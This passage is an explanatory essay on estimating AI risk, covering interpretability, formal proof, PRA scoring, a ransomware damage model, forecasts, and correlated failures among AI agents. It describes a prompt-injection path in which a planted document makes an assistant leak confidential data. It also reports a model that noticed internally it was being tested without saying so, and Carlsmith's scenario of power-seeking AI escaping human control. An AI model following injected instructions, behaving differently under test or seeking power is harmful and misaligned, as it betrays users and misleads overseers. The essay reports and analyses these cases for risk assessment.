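Some critics believe that complexity makes probability useless. They build on *Science and Complexity* (1948), in which the mathematician Warren Weaver distinguished two kinds of complexity. A gas has disorganized complexity. It has so many molecules, moving so haphazardly, that their averages are steady and statistics works well. Living bodies and economies have organized complexity because their parts depend on one another in structured ways, and Weaver thought the statistics used for gases would not work for them.

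Critics of banks' risk models have since argued that probability is useless for managing risks of this sort. They say any choice of probability curve is arbitrary, because a finite record always fits many different curves and a complex system's past is no guide to its future.

Insurers also have only finite records of house fires, yet they do well enough. The critics must therefore depend on the claim that complex systems change too much for their past to be informative, which is false for some complex systems. The atmosphere has many interacting parts, but when American forecasters give a 70 per cent chance of rain, it rains on roughly 70 per cent of those days. Living things were among Weaver's examples of organized complexity, yet life insurers set premiums without understanding the human body.

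The critics have a stronger case when it comes to extreme events. Suppose a bank's daily results have a standard deviation (a measure of their typical spread) of £1 million. The table compares the bell curve with a curve that has the same standard deviation but fatter tails, which make extreme results more likely.

| Loss in one day | Bell curve | Fat-tailed curve |
|---|---|---|
| More than £2 million | 1 day in 44 | 1 day in 49 |
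| More than £5 million | 1 day in 3.5 million | 1 day in 617 |

The fat-tailed curve is Student's *t* with three degrees of freedom. A bank that checked only how often it lost more than £2 million could hardly tell the curves apart. But it should expect a £5 million loss once in two and a half years of trading under the fat-tailed curve, and once in 14,000 years under the other.

The risk of rare events is hard to estimate from a short record, even in simple systems. Complexity makes this harder when the parts react to one another, as traders and AI agents do, because the system may change before anyone has collected a long record.

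### Looking inside AI models

The closest thing to a complexity score for an AI model is its number of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, but this count is a weak indicator of risk. A model has the same number of parameters before training, when it produces gibberish, as it does afterwards. Training it to refuse dangerous requests changes the parameters' values but not their number. The count also doesn't reflect what people connect the model to. A model with access to a company's bank account is more dangerous than the same model when it can only answer questions.

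Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, could tell an analyst much more. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) describe the most ambitious hope for it as reading a neural network the way people read a computer program. They also explain why this is hard. Each of the network's simple units, called neurons, often contributes to several features of the computation. Researchers can split the neurons' activity into a larger set of cleaner components. But all those components share a narrow channel inside the model, so the connection between two of them can look strong even if they are never active together. Someone reading the network like a program would then see a mechanism that does nothing useful in the model.

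Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire is more optimistic. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that researchers misread the early evidence that networks pack unrelated ideas into the same neuron. In 2023 a project he had started at OpenAI could interpret about 1.7 per cent of a model's neurons. With better tools and a newer open model, Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90 per cent of the units have one main job and that only 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. Jobs that look unrelated often grew out of one another. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself".

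Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), the pseudonymous writer testingthewaters adds that outsiders do not know whether the techniques work on the leading companies' unpublished designs, though at least some of the work probably carries over. If Cammarata is right, analysts may get something like the parts list a fault tree needs, but they would still have to learn how often the parts fail together, as with the reactor's two pumps.

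Two leading research teams have turned away from seeking complete explanations of AI models. Google DeepMind's team described its move from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to more practical problems in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, December 2025). Anthropic's team followed a year later, when Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) that it now favours work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, and other needs had become urgent. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who monitor only the text may miss more. Anthropic also needs to find out why its models have misbehaved in real incidents.

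*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one practical tool, which translates a model's internal activity into ordinary language. The tool uses two copies of a model, trained together. One copy turns a snapshot of internal activity, a long list of numbers, into words. The other tries to rebuild the numbers from the words alone, and training rewards the pair when the rebuilt numbers are close to the originals. When Anthropic's researchers used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release, they found cases in which the model had registered internally that it was being tested but had not written this. Test results from such a model may make it look safer than it is.

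The reward depends on rebuilding the numbers, not on whether the description is true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings by other methods. Lindsey reports that Anthropic now uses tools of this kind in monitoring its deployed models, but that they are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence. The tools may help people notice more failures, but people cannot yet use them to rule a failure out.

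### Proof instead of measurement

Developers cannot rule out failures with a general inspector, because no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it can ever do some particular harm. The American mathematician Henry Rice published a proof of this in 1953. His theorem applies to every property of what programs do, as opposed to how their code looks, unless all programs have the property or none do.

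Suppose, for example, that an inspector could always tell whether a program will open a certain valve. Any program can be built into a new one that runs it in isolation and then opens the valve. The new program opens the valve only if the original one finishes, so the inspector could also tell which programs ever finish. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that, so no such inspector can exist.

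Rice's theorem doesn't rule out an inspector that sometimes answers "don't know", and people can still settle particular cases. In 2024 an online group finished working out which Turing machines (very simple imaginary computers) with five states and two symbols ever stop when started on a blank tape. The longest-running one that stops takes 47,176,870 steps. Settling all the cases took researchers decades, even though these programs are extremely short.

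A language model does a fixed amount of work for each word it produces, and the number of prompts of a given length is finite, so in principle someone could check every one. But a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 word pieces has 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of 1,000 pieces each.

A formal proof can cover every input without anyone having to test each one. For the pump program, an engineer could prove that whenever the water level reads below 2, the program sends a start command to every pump. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues announced a proof of this kind for seL4, the core of an operating system, showing that its roughly 8,700 lines of code do what a precise specification requires. The work took about 20 person-years. It did not require a complexity score, although the proof would have been far harder for a larger and messier program.

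Littlewood explains why such an argument can be more believable than a tiny failure rate. He might accept that a very simple system has no design faults, because someone can establish that by logic. He would not accept that a complex system fails only once in a billion hours. Anyone who claims that rate admits that the system may contain faults, and then has to show that those faults almost never cause a failure.

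However, a system can fail despite a valid proof if the proof describes the world wrongly or incompletely. The pump program would pass its proof and still let the core overheat if the gauge stuck at 3, or if the pumps were needed at 4. The proof covers only the program, not the gauge, and nuclear engineers have to determine the right threshold. Proofs about software usually also assume that the processor works as its manual describes. In 2018 researchers revealed two flaws in common processors, Meltdown and Spectre, that let one program infer another's secrets from small differences in timing. Proofs that ignored timing could not have ruled out these flaws.

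For AI, the hardest part is describing the desired behavior. In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues proved properties of small neural networks, with 300 neurons each, that advise drones on avoiding collisions. They could define those properties using distances, angles and speeds. Nobody knows how to define "does not help a poisoner" that precisely, so a developer would not know what to prove about a language model even if the proof were easy.

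Developers can prove things more easily about the ordinary software around a model than about the model itself. For example, they could prove that a payment system blocks every transfer above £100, whatever the model outputs, without knowing how complex the model is. The proof would not rule out a harmful payment of £90, or a thousand such payments.

If failures are frequent enough, analysts can estimate the risk by counting them, without measuring the system's complexity or proving anything about it. Waymo's analysts could count injury crashes without knowing how complicated the cars' software is, because crashes are recorded whatever causes them. But no record is long enough to support a claim of less than one failure in a billion hours. Anyone making that claim has to explain why the failure will not happen, and cannot do so with a cyclomatic number or a parameter count.

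## What do the risk calculations made for AI rest on?

Analysts have few records of harm from AI, so they fill most of the gaps with judgement. Some build detailed models and estimate each step, while others ask experts directly for the probability of a catastrophe.

### A report card for an AI system

In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment set out a version of PRA for general-purpose AI. Assessors using the method fill in a spreadsheet. The team chose to cover many risks roughly instead of a few precisely.

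Assessors start from a list of the system's characteristics, in four groups, because a trained model has no parts list. Capabilities are what the system can do, such as planning. Domain knowledge is the information it contains about dangerous subjects, such as biology. Affordances are what people have connected it to, such as the internet. Impact domains are the people, institutions and ecosystems the system could harm. Each group divides into finer levels, down to single hazards, and assessors must add hazards relevant to the system they are assessing.

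They imagine each characteristic in turn at the highest level plausible for this system, with everything else unchanged. They also consider harm the system could do through either competence or incompetence. It might plan an attack on a power grid very well, or run a power plant badly because it misunderstands cause and effect. Wisakanto and colleagues think harm through competence is harder to predict and likely to do more damage, because tests usually look for failures at an intended task.

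Assessors then trace a path from the system to the harm. In one example, a company's AI assistant looks up answers in a store of documents:

1. The assistant can add outside documents to the store by itself.
2. An attacker can therefore plant a document with hidden instructions.
3. The assistant stores the document.
4. Later it retrieves the document while answering an ordinary question, and follows the instructions.
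5. It sends confidential data to the attacker.
6. People lose their privacy.

Assessors can build such a path forwards, like an event tree, or backwards from the harm, like a fault tree. For each path they choose a severity level and a likelihood level. The six severity levels start at 1, 20, 700, 40,000, 3.5 million and 500 million deaths, with rough equivalents for money, jobs and other kinds of damage. Each threshold above the first is a rounded product of successive Fibonacci numbers (21, 21 × 34, 21 × 34 × 55 and so on). Wisakanto and colleagues chose this sequence because it gives a practical scale and grows faster and faster, as they expect AI harms to do as those harms spread through society.

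Most of the likelihood levels span a factor of ten. Suppose an assessor gives a 1 in 5 chance that a system has some dangerous capability, a 1 in 10 chance that, if so, someone misuses it, and a 1 in 10 chance that the misuse kills at least 700 people. The product is 1 in 500, which falls in the level from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. The spreadsheet looks up this combination of likelihood and severity and returns a risk level of 5 on a scale from 0 to 9.

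Wisakanto and colleagues use broad bands instead of exact probabilities because they think a precise figure for an unprecedented event would be spurious. A broad band also saves the assessor from working out a separate margin of error. But an assessor can easily choose the wrong band. If each of the three probabilities above were too low by a factor of three, the true chance would be about 1 in 19, and if each were too high by the same factor, it would be 1 in 13,500. The risk level could then be anything from 3 to 6.

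The spreadsheet lists familiar events to help assessors choose a band, and some of these are in the wrong place. The chance of throwing a double six three times running is 1 in 46,656, but the table puts it between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. It also swaps two poker hands, four of a kind and the straight flush. No band covers chances between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a trillion, a range that includes the airliner standard of one in a billion. The spreadsheet is described as an early version, and these problems could be corrected in an afternoon. Until then they matter, because assessors without data have little else to go on.

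Assessors can use any available test results as evidence. For example, if hired attackers got past a safety filter in 30 per cent of attempts, assessors can use that figure to help estimate one step of a path. Assessors must write down their evidence, assumptions and doubts for every scenario. Team members make separate estimates before discussing large differences, and the team uses the highest well-argued estimate.

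The results appear on a report card, which shows the highest risk level found for each group of characteristics and the highest overall. Using the maximum prevents an average from hiding a serious danger. But each extra scenario can raise the result and never lower it, so a thorough assessment of a fairly safe system may look worse than a hasty assessment of a dangerous one. The card includes a code for how deep the assessment went, which should discourage people from comparing assessments of different depths. The card also doesn't add risks together, so fifty scenarios at level 5 look the same as one.

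### Pricing a ransomware attack

The French non-profit SaferAI took a narrower approach, considering one kind of risk and measuring harm in dollars per year. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) argues that numbers make it easier to find out that a model is wrong. Analysts who predict a tenfold rise in damage know they must revise their model if none appears, whereas analysts who predict only that damage will rise "significantly" can always claim to have been right.

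Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to criminals and spies who use AI for cyberattacks. It has six steps:

1. Choose scenarios, each with a type of attacker, a type of target and a method of attack. Murray and colleagues chose nine, from amateur email fraud to espionage by states.
2. Model each scenario with four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does.
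3. Estimate these factors for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help.
4. Choose benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, to stand for how capable an AI model is.
5. Ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve a given task.
6. Combine the answers by Monte Carlo simulation, which gives a range of yearly damage for each scenario.

One scenario concerns ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The attackers are gangs of about ten people, and their targets are companies with 75 to 250 employees. Murray and colleagues calculate the damage without AI as follows:

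10 gangs × 200 attempts × 0.064 × $0.8 million = $102 million a year

Only some of these numbers come from data. To get ten gangs, Murray and colleagues assumed that 700 groups and individuals rent ransomware from its developers, and that about 200 of them are gangs of the right size. They then kept the 40 per cent that they thought attack companies of this size, of those the 40 per cent that both steal and lock data, and of those the 29 per cent that get in through a software flaw. The last two shares come from industry surveys. Their range for the number of gangs is 1 to 40, which alone moves the total from $10 million to $410 million.

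The 200 attempts are a compromise between three yearly estimates: 150 based on a gang's working hours, 350 based on the number of successful attacks per criminal, and 400 based on the income a gang needs to stay motivated. The last two assume that 10 per cent of attempts succeed. With the 6.4 per cent that Murray and colleagues actually use, they rise to about 550 and 625.

The 6.4 per cent is the product of the probabilities of nine steps, including breaking in (60 per cent), running malicious code (50 per cent) and gaining an administrator's powers (70 per cent). The damage consists of about $650,000 for recovery and an average ransom of $165,000, assuming that 30 per cent of victims pay.

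Murray and colleagues checked whether the total was plausible. If it is right, a gang member earns perhaps $150,000 a year, and all ransomware criminals together collect about $600 million. Chainalysis, a company that tracks cryptocurrency payments, counted $813 million in 2024. The two figures are reasonably close for such a rough calculation, but comparing them tests only the estimate for a world without AI, and only the ransoms, which are a fifth of the damage.

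### From a test score to a victim

Murray and colleagues measured AI capability with two benchmarks of 40 tasks each. Cybench consists of hacking puzzles, and BountyBench uses real software flaws that a model must find, exploit or repair. The researchers described two levels of AI, the best models of October 2025 and a model that could solve every task in both benchmarks.

Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts invited agreed to take part. For each factor they had to estimate, each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a degree of confidence in that range. They then discussed their reasons and answered again. This took so long that they covered only the ransomware scenario. For the other eight scenarios, a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, replaced the experts by playing five characters, such as a malware analyst and a threat-intelligence analyst. It also repeated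 the ransomware scenario for comparison.

The published figures from these simulated experts show how the four factors combine. The last column of the table uses the experts' most likely values for the AI of October 2025, but keeps the old values for the number of attempts, the ransom and the steps that nobody re-estimated.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 12 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 200 |
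| Chance of success | 6.4% | 10.4% |
| Damage per success | $815,000 | $868,000 |
| Total per year | $104 million | $217 million |

(The first total differs from $102 million only because Murray and colleagues rounded the damage.) The total doubles because small gains at several steps of the attack multiply, although no single step becomes more than about a fifth or a quarter more likely to succeed. This is a simplified calculation, since multiplying the most likely values does not give a proper average. The simulation instead draws from the whole range of each factor.

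Those ranges are wide. The simulated experts' 90 per cent range for the number of gangs with AI runs from 4 to 58, compared with 1 to 40 without it. Their range for the chance of breaking in is 18 to 93 per cent. The human experts expected AI to raise the total by much more than the simulated ones did, in some comparisons over ten times as much. The two groups agreed closely on probabilities, but the language model's estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs, were up to 70 per cent lower than the human experts'.

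In seven of the nine scenarios, the calculated risk rose with the AI of October 2025. In the other two, espionage by states and ransomware against large companies, it fell. The simulated experts thought that AI tools might slow skilled attackers down, but part of the fall came from the arithmetic. Suppose the number of gangs without AI is between 1 and 40 and most likely 10. For quantities like this, Murray and colleagues use a curve whose average is

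(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

which gives 13.5. An estimator who also thinks 10 most likely, but gives a range of 8 to 12, gets an average of 10. The calculated risk falls by a quarter, although nobody expects fewer gangs. Murray and colleagues found that the language model often gave ranges that were too narrow in this way.

It also sometimes estimated a lower risk from an AI that could solve a harder task, although its instructions said that such an AI could solve all the easier ones too. The humans also made mistakes. One estimated a factor at a third of its value without AI, apparently ignoring the starting figure, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI.

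Murray and colleagues connect the benchmarks to the damage only through these opinions, and they acknowledge that no objectively verifiable data link a model's score to an attacker's success. Some of the pairings are also weak. For want of a better benchmark, the team uses Cybench to predict how ransom negotiations will go, because it includes tasks on encryption. They assume that attackers can get round any safeguards on the model, and they leave out defenders who use AI. They advise against basing decisions on the exact figures.

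Researchers could test the link with a controlled experiment that gives AI to some attackers and not others. That is expensive, nobody can run it on a state's spies, and it would only cover existing models. Murray and colleagues checked their AI estimates by comparing human and simulated experts and by having one specialist look for implausible values, but neither check tests a prediction against later attacks.

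Such a test would be possible in principle, but its results would be hard to interpret. According to a survey by the security company Sophos, the average ransom paid fell from $2 million to $1 million in a single year, while AI models were improving. Swings of that size could easily mask a doubling of damage caused by AI.

### Stories for underwriters

SaferAI's method works only for attacks that people already understand. Murray and colleagues say that an entirely new kind would require a different approach. Carpenter and colleagues worry most about catastrophes that nobody has imagined. They propose that one group write detailed stories of disasters and that another, made up of insurance underwriters, estimate their probabilities and losses. Officials or company managers would then combine the results, and the process would repeat.

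Their model is an exercise that American insurers carry out under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act. In one version, a car bomb with 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium explodes at a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 on a Tuesday morning, and the wind carries the caesium north-east. The insurers must estimate what they would pay for damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers.

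The detail lets an insurer answer the question by looking up which buildings it covers near that corner. But the government asks only for the losses and supplies everything else. An underwriter assessing an AI catastrophe scenario would also have to estimate its probability without any records to consult, and would often have to estimate the losses too.

Detailed stories can also distort judgement. In the early 1980s the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of people how likely it was that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people within a year, and another group how likely it was that an earthquake in California would cause such a flood. The second group gave the higher probability, even though any such flood in California is also a flood in North America. A cause makes a story easier to believe, and Carpenter and colleagues want their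 stories to include many causes.

Their partial answer is to keep the writers and the underwriters independent, so that nobody prices their own story. They also expect the process to calm some fears, because a vaguely feared outcome may seem less likely once someone has to write down every event that would lead to it. An experiment could show whether underwriters would avoid being swayed by a good story.

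### Asking for the probability directly

The simplest method is to ask people for their estimates instead of building a model. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 people. About half were specialists in AI, nuclear war and other dangers, and the rest were superforecasters, people who had done exceptionally well in earlier forecasting contests. The table shows their median forecasts for AI.

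| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years | 2.1% | 12% |
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |

The participants spent months trying to persuade one another, with prizes for good arguments, but the gap hardly narrowed. These figures are now historical, since the tournament ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

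In 2025 the institute checked the tournament's short-term forecasts and found that both groups had underestimated AI progress. Across four questions on the subject, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and the experts 24.6 per cent. For example, AI models achieved a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had put the chance of this happening so soon at 2.3 per cent, and the experts at 8.6 per cent.

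Over all the short-term questions, which covered other subjects too, the two groups did about equally well, and people with accurate short-term forecasts did not lean towards either high or low estimates of long-term risk. These results don't show that the experts are also closer to the truth about extinction. Faster progress means AI could be dangerous sooner, but whether people could control it is a separate question.

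Surveys reach more people, but their results can depend heavily on how the questions are worded. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. When they asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, the median answer was 5 per cent. When they asked other researchers about the same outcome resulting from people's inability to control AI, the median was 10 per cent. The second outcome is one way for the first to happen, so it cannot be more likely. No researcher answered both versions, so no individual was inconsistent, but the median was twice as high when the question named a cause, much as people rated a flood more likely when an earthquake was given as its cause.

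The response scale can affect estimates even more than the wording of the question. The Forecasting Research Institute also surveyed members of the public about the risk of extinction from AI. Their median estimate fell from a few per cent to less than one in a million when the question asked for odds and gave examples of rare events. The familiar events in Wisakanto and colleagues' spreadsheet could influence assessors' estimates in the same way.

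### Are these numbers good enough for policy?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (July 2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that estimates of the probability of extinction by AI rest on personal judgement. An insurer can count similar past events, but nothing like extinction by AI has happened before. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of motion, but no comparable theory predicts what advanced AI will do. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that a government should not use a judgement that others have no reason to share as grounds for restricting what people may do.

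They also rejected the defence that some forecasters have an excellent record. A record on ordinary questions shows little about skill with very small probabilities. A common scoring rule penalises forecasters by the square of the difference between the forecast and the result, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If a disaster with a true probability of 0.1 per cent doesn't happen, someone who said 0.1 per cent gets a penalty of 0.000001 and someone who said 1 per cent gets 0.0001. Both are tiny next to the 0.09 that a good forecaster gets for saying 70 per cent about something that then happens. A forecaster could therefore overstate the probability of every such disaster tenfold and still rank among the best. By the rule of three, it would take about 300 independent cases without a disaster to show that 1 per cent was too high.

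The writer Scott Alexander had defended such probabilities a few months earlier, in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. He pointed out that good forecasters do well on many one-off events for which they have no formal model, so their probabilities carry information. A number is also more informative than "unlikely". This is a good reply to the view that a probability without a model is meaningless, but it doesn't answer the point about tiny probabilities, because most of the forecasts that people have been able to score are about much more likely events.

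Another reply is that governments cannot avoid judging the risk. A minister who leaves AI unregulated also acts on a view of the risk, but may never have to state it. Wisakanto and colleagues add that for a global catastrophe the exact probability may not matter much. With eight billion people alive, the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent corresponds to about 30 million expected deaths and the experts' 3 per cent to 240 million. Either figure would justify a great deal of spending on safety.

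That argument works for measures whose downsides are small compared with the harm. It is weaker for measures with large downsides, such as delaying a technology that might also cure diseases, where a factor of eight could change the decision. It also works only if we have some assurance that the probability isn't a million times lower. Otherwise, any frightening story would justify any measure. Wisakanto and colleagues ask for a "reasoned non-trivial plausibility", which is still a rough judgement about probability. Narayanan and Kapoor preferred policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible. That is sensible where such policies exist, but it doesn't help with a measure that is worthwhile only if the danger is real.

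### What structure adds to opinion

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith tried to make his own judgement easier to examine. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), he divided the path to a catastrophe before 2070 into six steps, each conditional on the ones before:

- People can build AI systems that plan and act with advanced abilities: 65 per cent
- They have strong incentives to do so: 80 per cent
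- Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do: 40 per cent
- Some systems seek power in ways that do great damage: 65 per cent
- This grows until humanity permanently loses control: 40 per cent
- The result is an existential catastrophe: 95 per cent

Multiplying Carlsmith's probabilities for each step gives about 5 per cent. Reviewers who worked through his argument gave totals from 0.00002 per cent to more than 77 per cent, and Carlsmith himself later moved to above 10 per cent. Dividing the question into steps did not bring people to agree, but it did show where they differed. For example, someone who says 1 per cent and someone who says 50 per cent may find that they disagree about how easy it will be to build safe systems, which gives them more to argue about than the totals alone.

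Writing out the steps also reveals contradictions, such as a special case that gets a higher probability than the general one. But it can make the risk look too low. Multiplying the probabilities of six doubtful steps almost automatically gives a low number, which understates the risk if other paths lead to the same disaster. Wisakanto and colleagues look for many paths partly for this reason, but each added path requires more estimates that nobody can check.

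Engineers, including the seven teams at the ammonia plant, have had the same experience even with better data. A structured estimate becomes more accurate only when someone can check at least some of its steps against real events and correct them. The ransomware model allows this, since it implies that gangs of one type carry out about 128 successful attacks a year without AI. Investigators who broke up the ransomware group LockBit in 2024 found that it had about 190 affiliates and had attacked more than 2,500 victims in four years, and Murray and colleagues used those counts in their estimates. Carlsmith's first step can be checked in a similar way as AI models improve, but if his fifth step, the permanent loss of control, happened, nobody could use that result to correct the estimate.

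## Can risk assessment handle many AI agents acting on one another?

Companies increasingly run AI agents in groups. One agent may plan a job and hand parts of it to others, or bargain with an agent that works for another firm. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures of such groups by the agents' goals. Agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate, agents with different goals may come into conflict, and agents that are supposed to compete, such as rival sellers, may collude. Developers mostly test their systems one at a time, so they can easily miss all three kinds of failure.

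A PRA of such a group faces four difficulties. The agents can interact in too many ways to list, and they may fail together for the same reason. These two difficulties make the calculation harder, but the method still applies. The agents' actions can also feed back on themselves, which event trees and fault trees cannot handle but simulation can. The most serious difficulty is that the agents change their behaviour in response to one another, so a probability that was right when the analyst measured it can become wrong once they have adjusted.

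### Too many interactions to list

A hundred agents form 4,950 pairs, 161,700 groups of three and about 10³⁰ groups of all sizes. A computer that checked a billion groups a second would need about 3,000 times the age of the universe to check them all. The agents' choices multiply the cases further. Ten agents with ten possible actions each can produce 10 billion combinations of actions. Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018) point out in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* that a computer would have to store 100 billion numbers to record what each agent gains from each combination.

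Reactor engineers have the same problem with the thousands of parts in a plant, and they solve it by ignoring most of the combinations. Unconnected parts cannot disturb each other, and an analyst can treat identical parts as a class. If 100 copies of an agent do the same job, the analyst may only need to consider how many fail, which leaves 101 cases instead of about 10³⁰.

The shortcut works when the analyst knows which agents can affect which. In a reactor, the pipes and cables determine which parts can affect each other. But an AI agent with an email account can start dealing with a stranger's agent that the analyst doesn't know about, so the agents' owner has to restrict whom they can contact before anyone can map the possible interactions.

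### Failing together

Suppose that each of 100 agents fails on 1 per cent of days, and that the company can cope unless ten or more fail on the same day. The table compares three possible causes of the failures.

| Source of the failures | Average failures per day | Ten or more fail | All 100 fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 1 | 8 days in 100 million | Practically never |
| A tenth come from a fault in one model that all the agents use | 1 | 1 day in 1,000 | 1 day in 1,000 |
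| A tenth come from faults in ten unrelated models, each used by ten agents | 1 | 1 day in 100 | Practically never |

If the agents failed independently, the company would have a bad day about once in 36,000 years. With the shared fault, it would have one about every three years, even though each agent fails just as often. Even if only one failure in 1,000 came from the shared fault, bad days would be about 130 times as frequent as if all failures were independent. The same calculation applies to an insurer covering 100 firms that use the same model.

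Spreading the agents over ten unrelated models makes it practically impossible for all of them to fail at once. But a day with ten failures becomes ten times more likely than with one model, because any of ten faults could now disable ten agents. Whether diversity helps therefore depends on how many simultaneous failures the company can survive.

PRA can already represent such dependence with the beta factor that engineers use for pumps, but analysts lack the data to estimate it for AI agents. Under the rule of three, a company would have to run its agents for 3,000 days, more than eight years, without a joint failure to show that such failures happen less than once in 1,000 days. The best substitute so far comes from tests of whether different models make the same mistakes.

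*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. In one dataset, 71 models answered about 14,000 questions with three wrong options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time on average, against 33 per cent expected by chance. In another dataset, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the figure was 42 per cent, against 13 per cent expected by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did pairs of highly accurate models from different companies. Better models fail less often, but buying them from several suppliers may give less protection than it seems to.

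Newer work shows the same pattern. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote among 15 models got 84.3 per cent of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5 per cent. If 15 models were each right 75 per cent of the time and made independent errors, their majority would be right about 98 per cent of the time.

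These agreement figures cannot simply replace the beta factor, because they measure how often two models make the same mistake when both are wrong, and the analyst needs to know how often both are wrong at once. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) comes closer to measuring that. All 37 models in the study failed the same 160 questions out of more than 12,000. Even if each model had been wrong half the time, independent errors would almost certainly have produced no question that all 37 failed. But some questions are harder for every model, and in some cases the models agreed because the question was flawed. Exam questions are also very different from the work of an agent that manages a company's orders.

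Kim and colleagues also ran a simulation nearer to real use, in which 20 firms each ranked job applicants with a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3 per cent if the firms had ranked them at random. Part of this gap comes from models correctly ranking the same unsuited applicants low, so it overstates the models' shared error.

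Kim and colleagues used one model to grade the answers of others. It overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too. A model can therefore miss the mistakes of different models as well as those of its own copies.

An analyst can still draw a useful conclusion from such uncertain data. If the shared fault causes between 1 and 50 per cent of each agent's failures, all 100 agents fail together at a rate between 1 day in 10,000 and 1 day in 200. Even the lowest rate is more than 1,000 times the rate for independent failures.

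### The flash crash

On 6 May 2010, American shares lost about $1 trillion in value in 15 minutes and soon recovered most of it. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the regulators' account. At 2.32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The value of these contracts follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The company's program aimed to sell an amount equal to 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.

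High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and resold them to one another. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up with only about 200 more than they started with, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Each resale added to the volume, and higher volume made the selling program sell faster.

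A simplified calculation shows how much such a loop can matter. Suppose other investors trade 10,000 contracts a minute, and each contract that the program sells leads to *m* trades in all, counting the sale itself and the resales. If the program's sales settle at a steady rate *S* per minute, then:

S = 0.09 × (10,000 + mS)

S = 900 / (1 − 0.09m)

| Trades per contract sold (m) | Program's sales per minute |
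|---|---|
| 1 | 989 |
| 5 | 1,636 |
| 10 | 9,000 |
| 12 | Keep rising |

The program's sales rise by about two-thirds when trades per contract go from one to five, and multiply by more than five when they go from five to ten. Somewhere above 11 trades per contract, sales never settle at a steady rate, and the program sells faster and faster until it runs out of contracts or somebody stops it.

In reality the program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2.45 p.m. By then, orders to buy the E-mini had fallen below 1 per cent of their level at the start of the day. The exchange automatically paused trading for five seconds, and the price then steadied and began to recover. But some individual shares and funds kept falling. Between 2.40 and 3 p.m., investors made more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60 per cent above or below those at 2.40.

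No part of this chain malfunctioned. The selling program followed its instructions. Kirilenko and colleagues studied every trade in the contract over four days and found that high-frequency traders responded to prices during the crash much as they had before it. Hammond and colleagues report that later research found these traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it.

An analyst drawing a fault tree would therefore have had nothing to put at the bottom. An event tree could have included a huge sale in a nervous market, but the size of the price fall depended on how selling and reselling drove each other, and an event tree has no branches that lead back to an earlier point. A simulation can include such loops, but the analyst would still have needed to know the 9 per cent rule before the crash, and sellers do not usually disclose how their programs work.

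### Experiments with groups of AI agents

The trading programs of 2010 followed fairly simple rules. Researchers have since begun to study groups of agents built on language models, usually in small artificial tasks.

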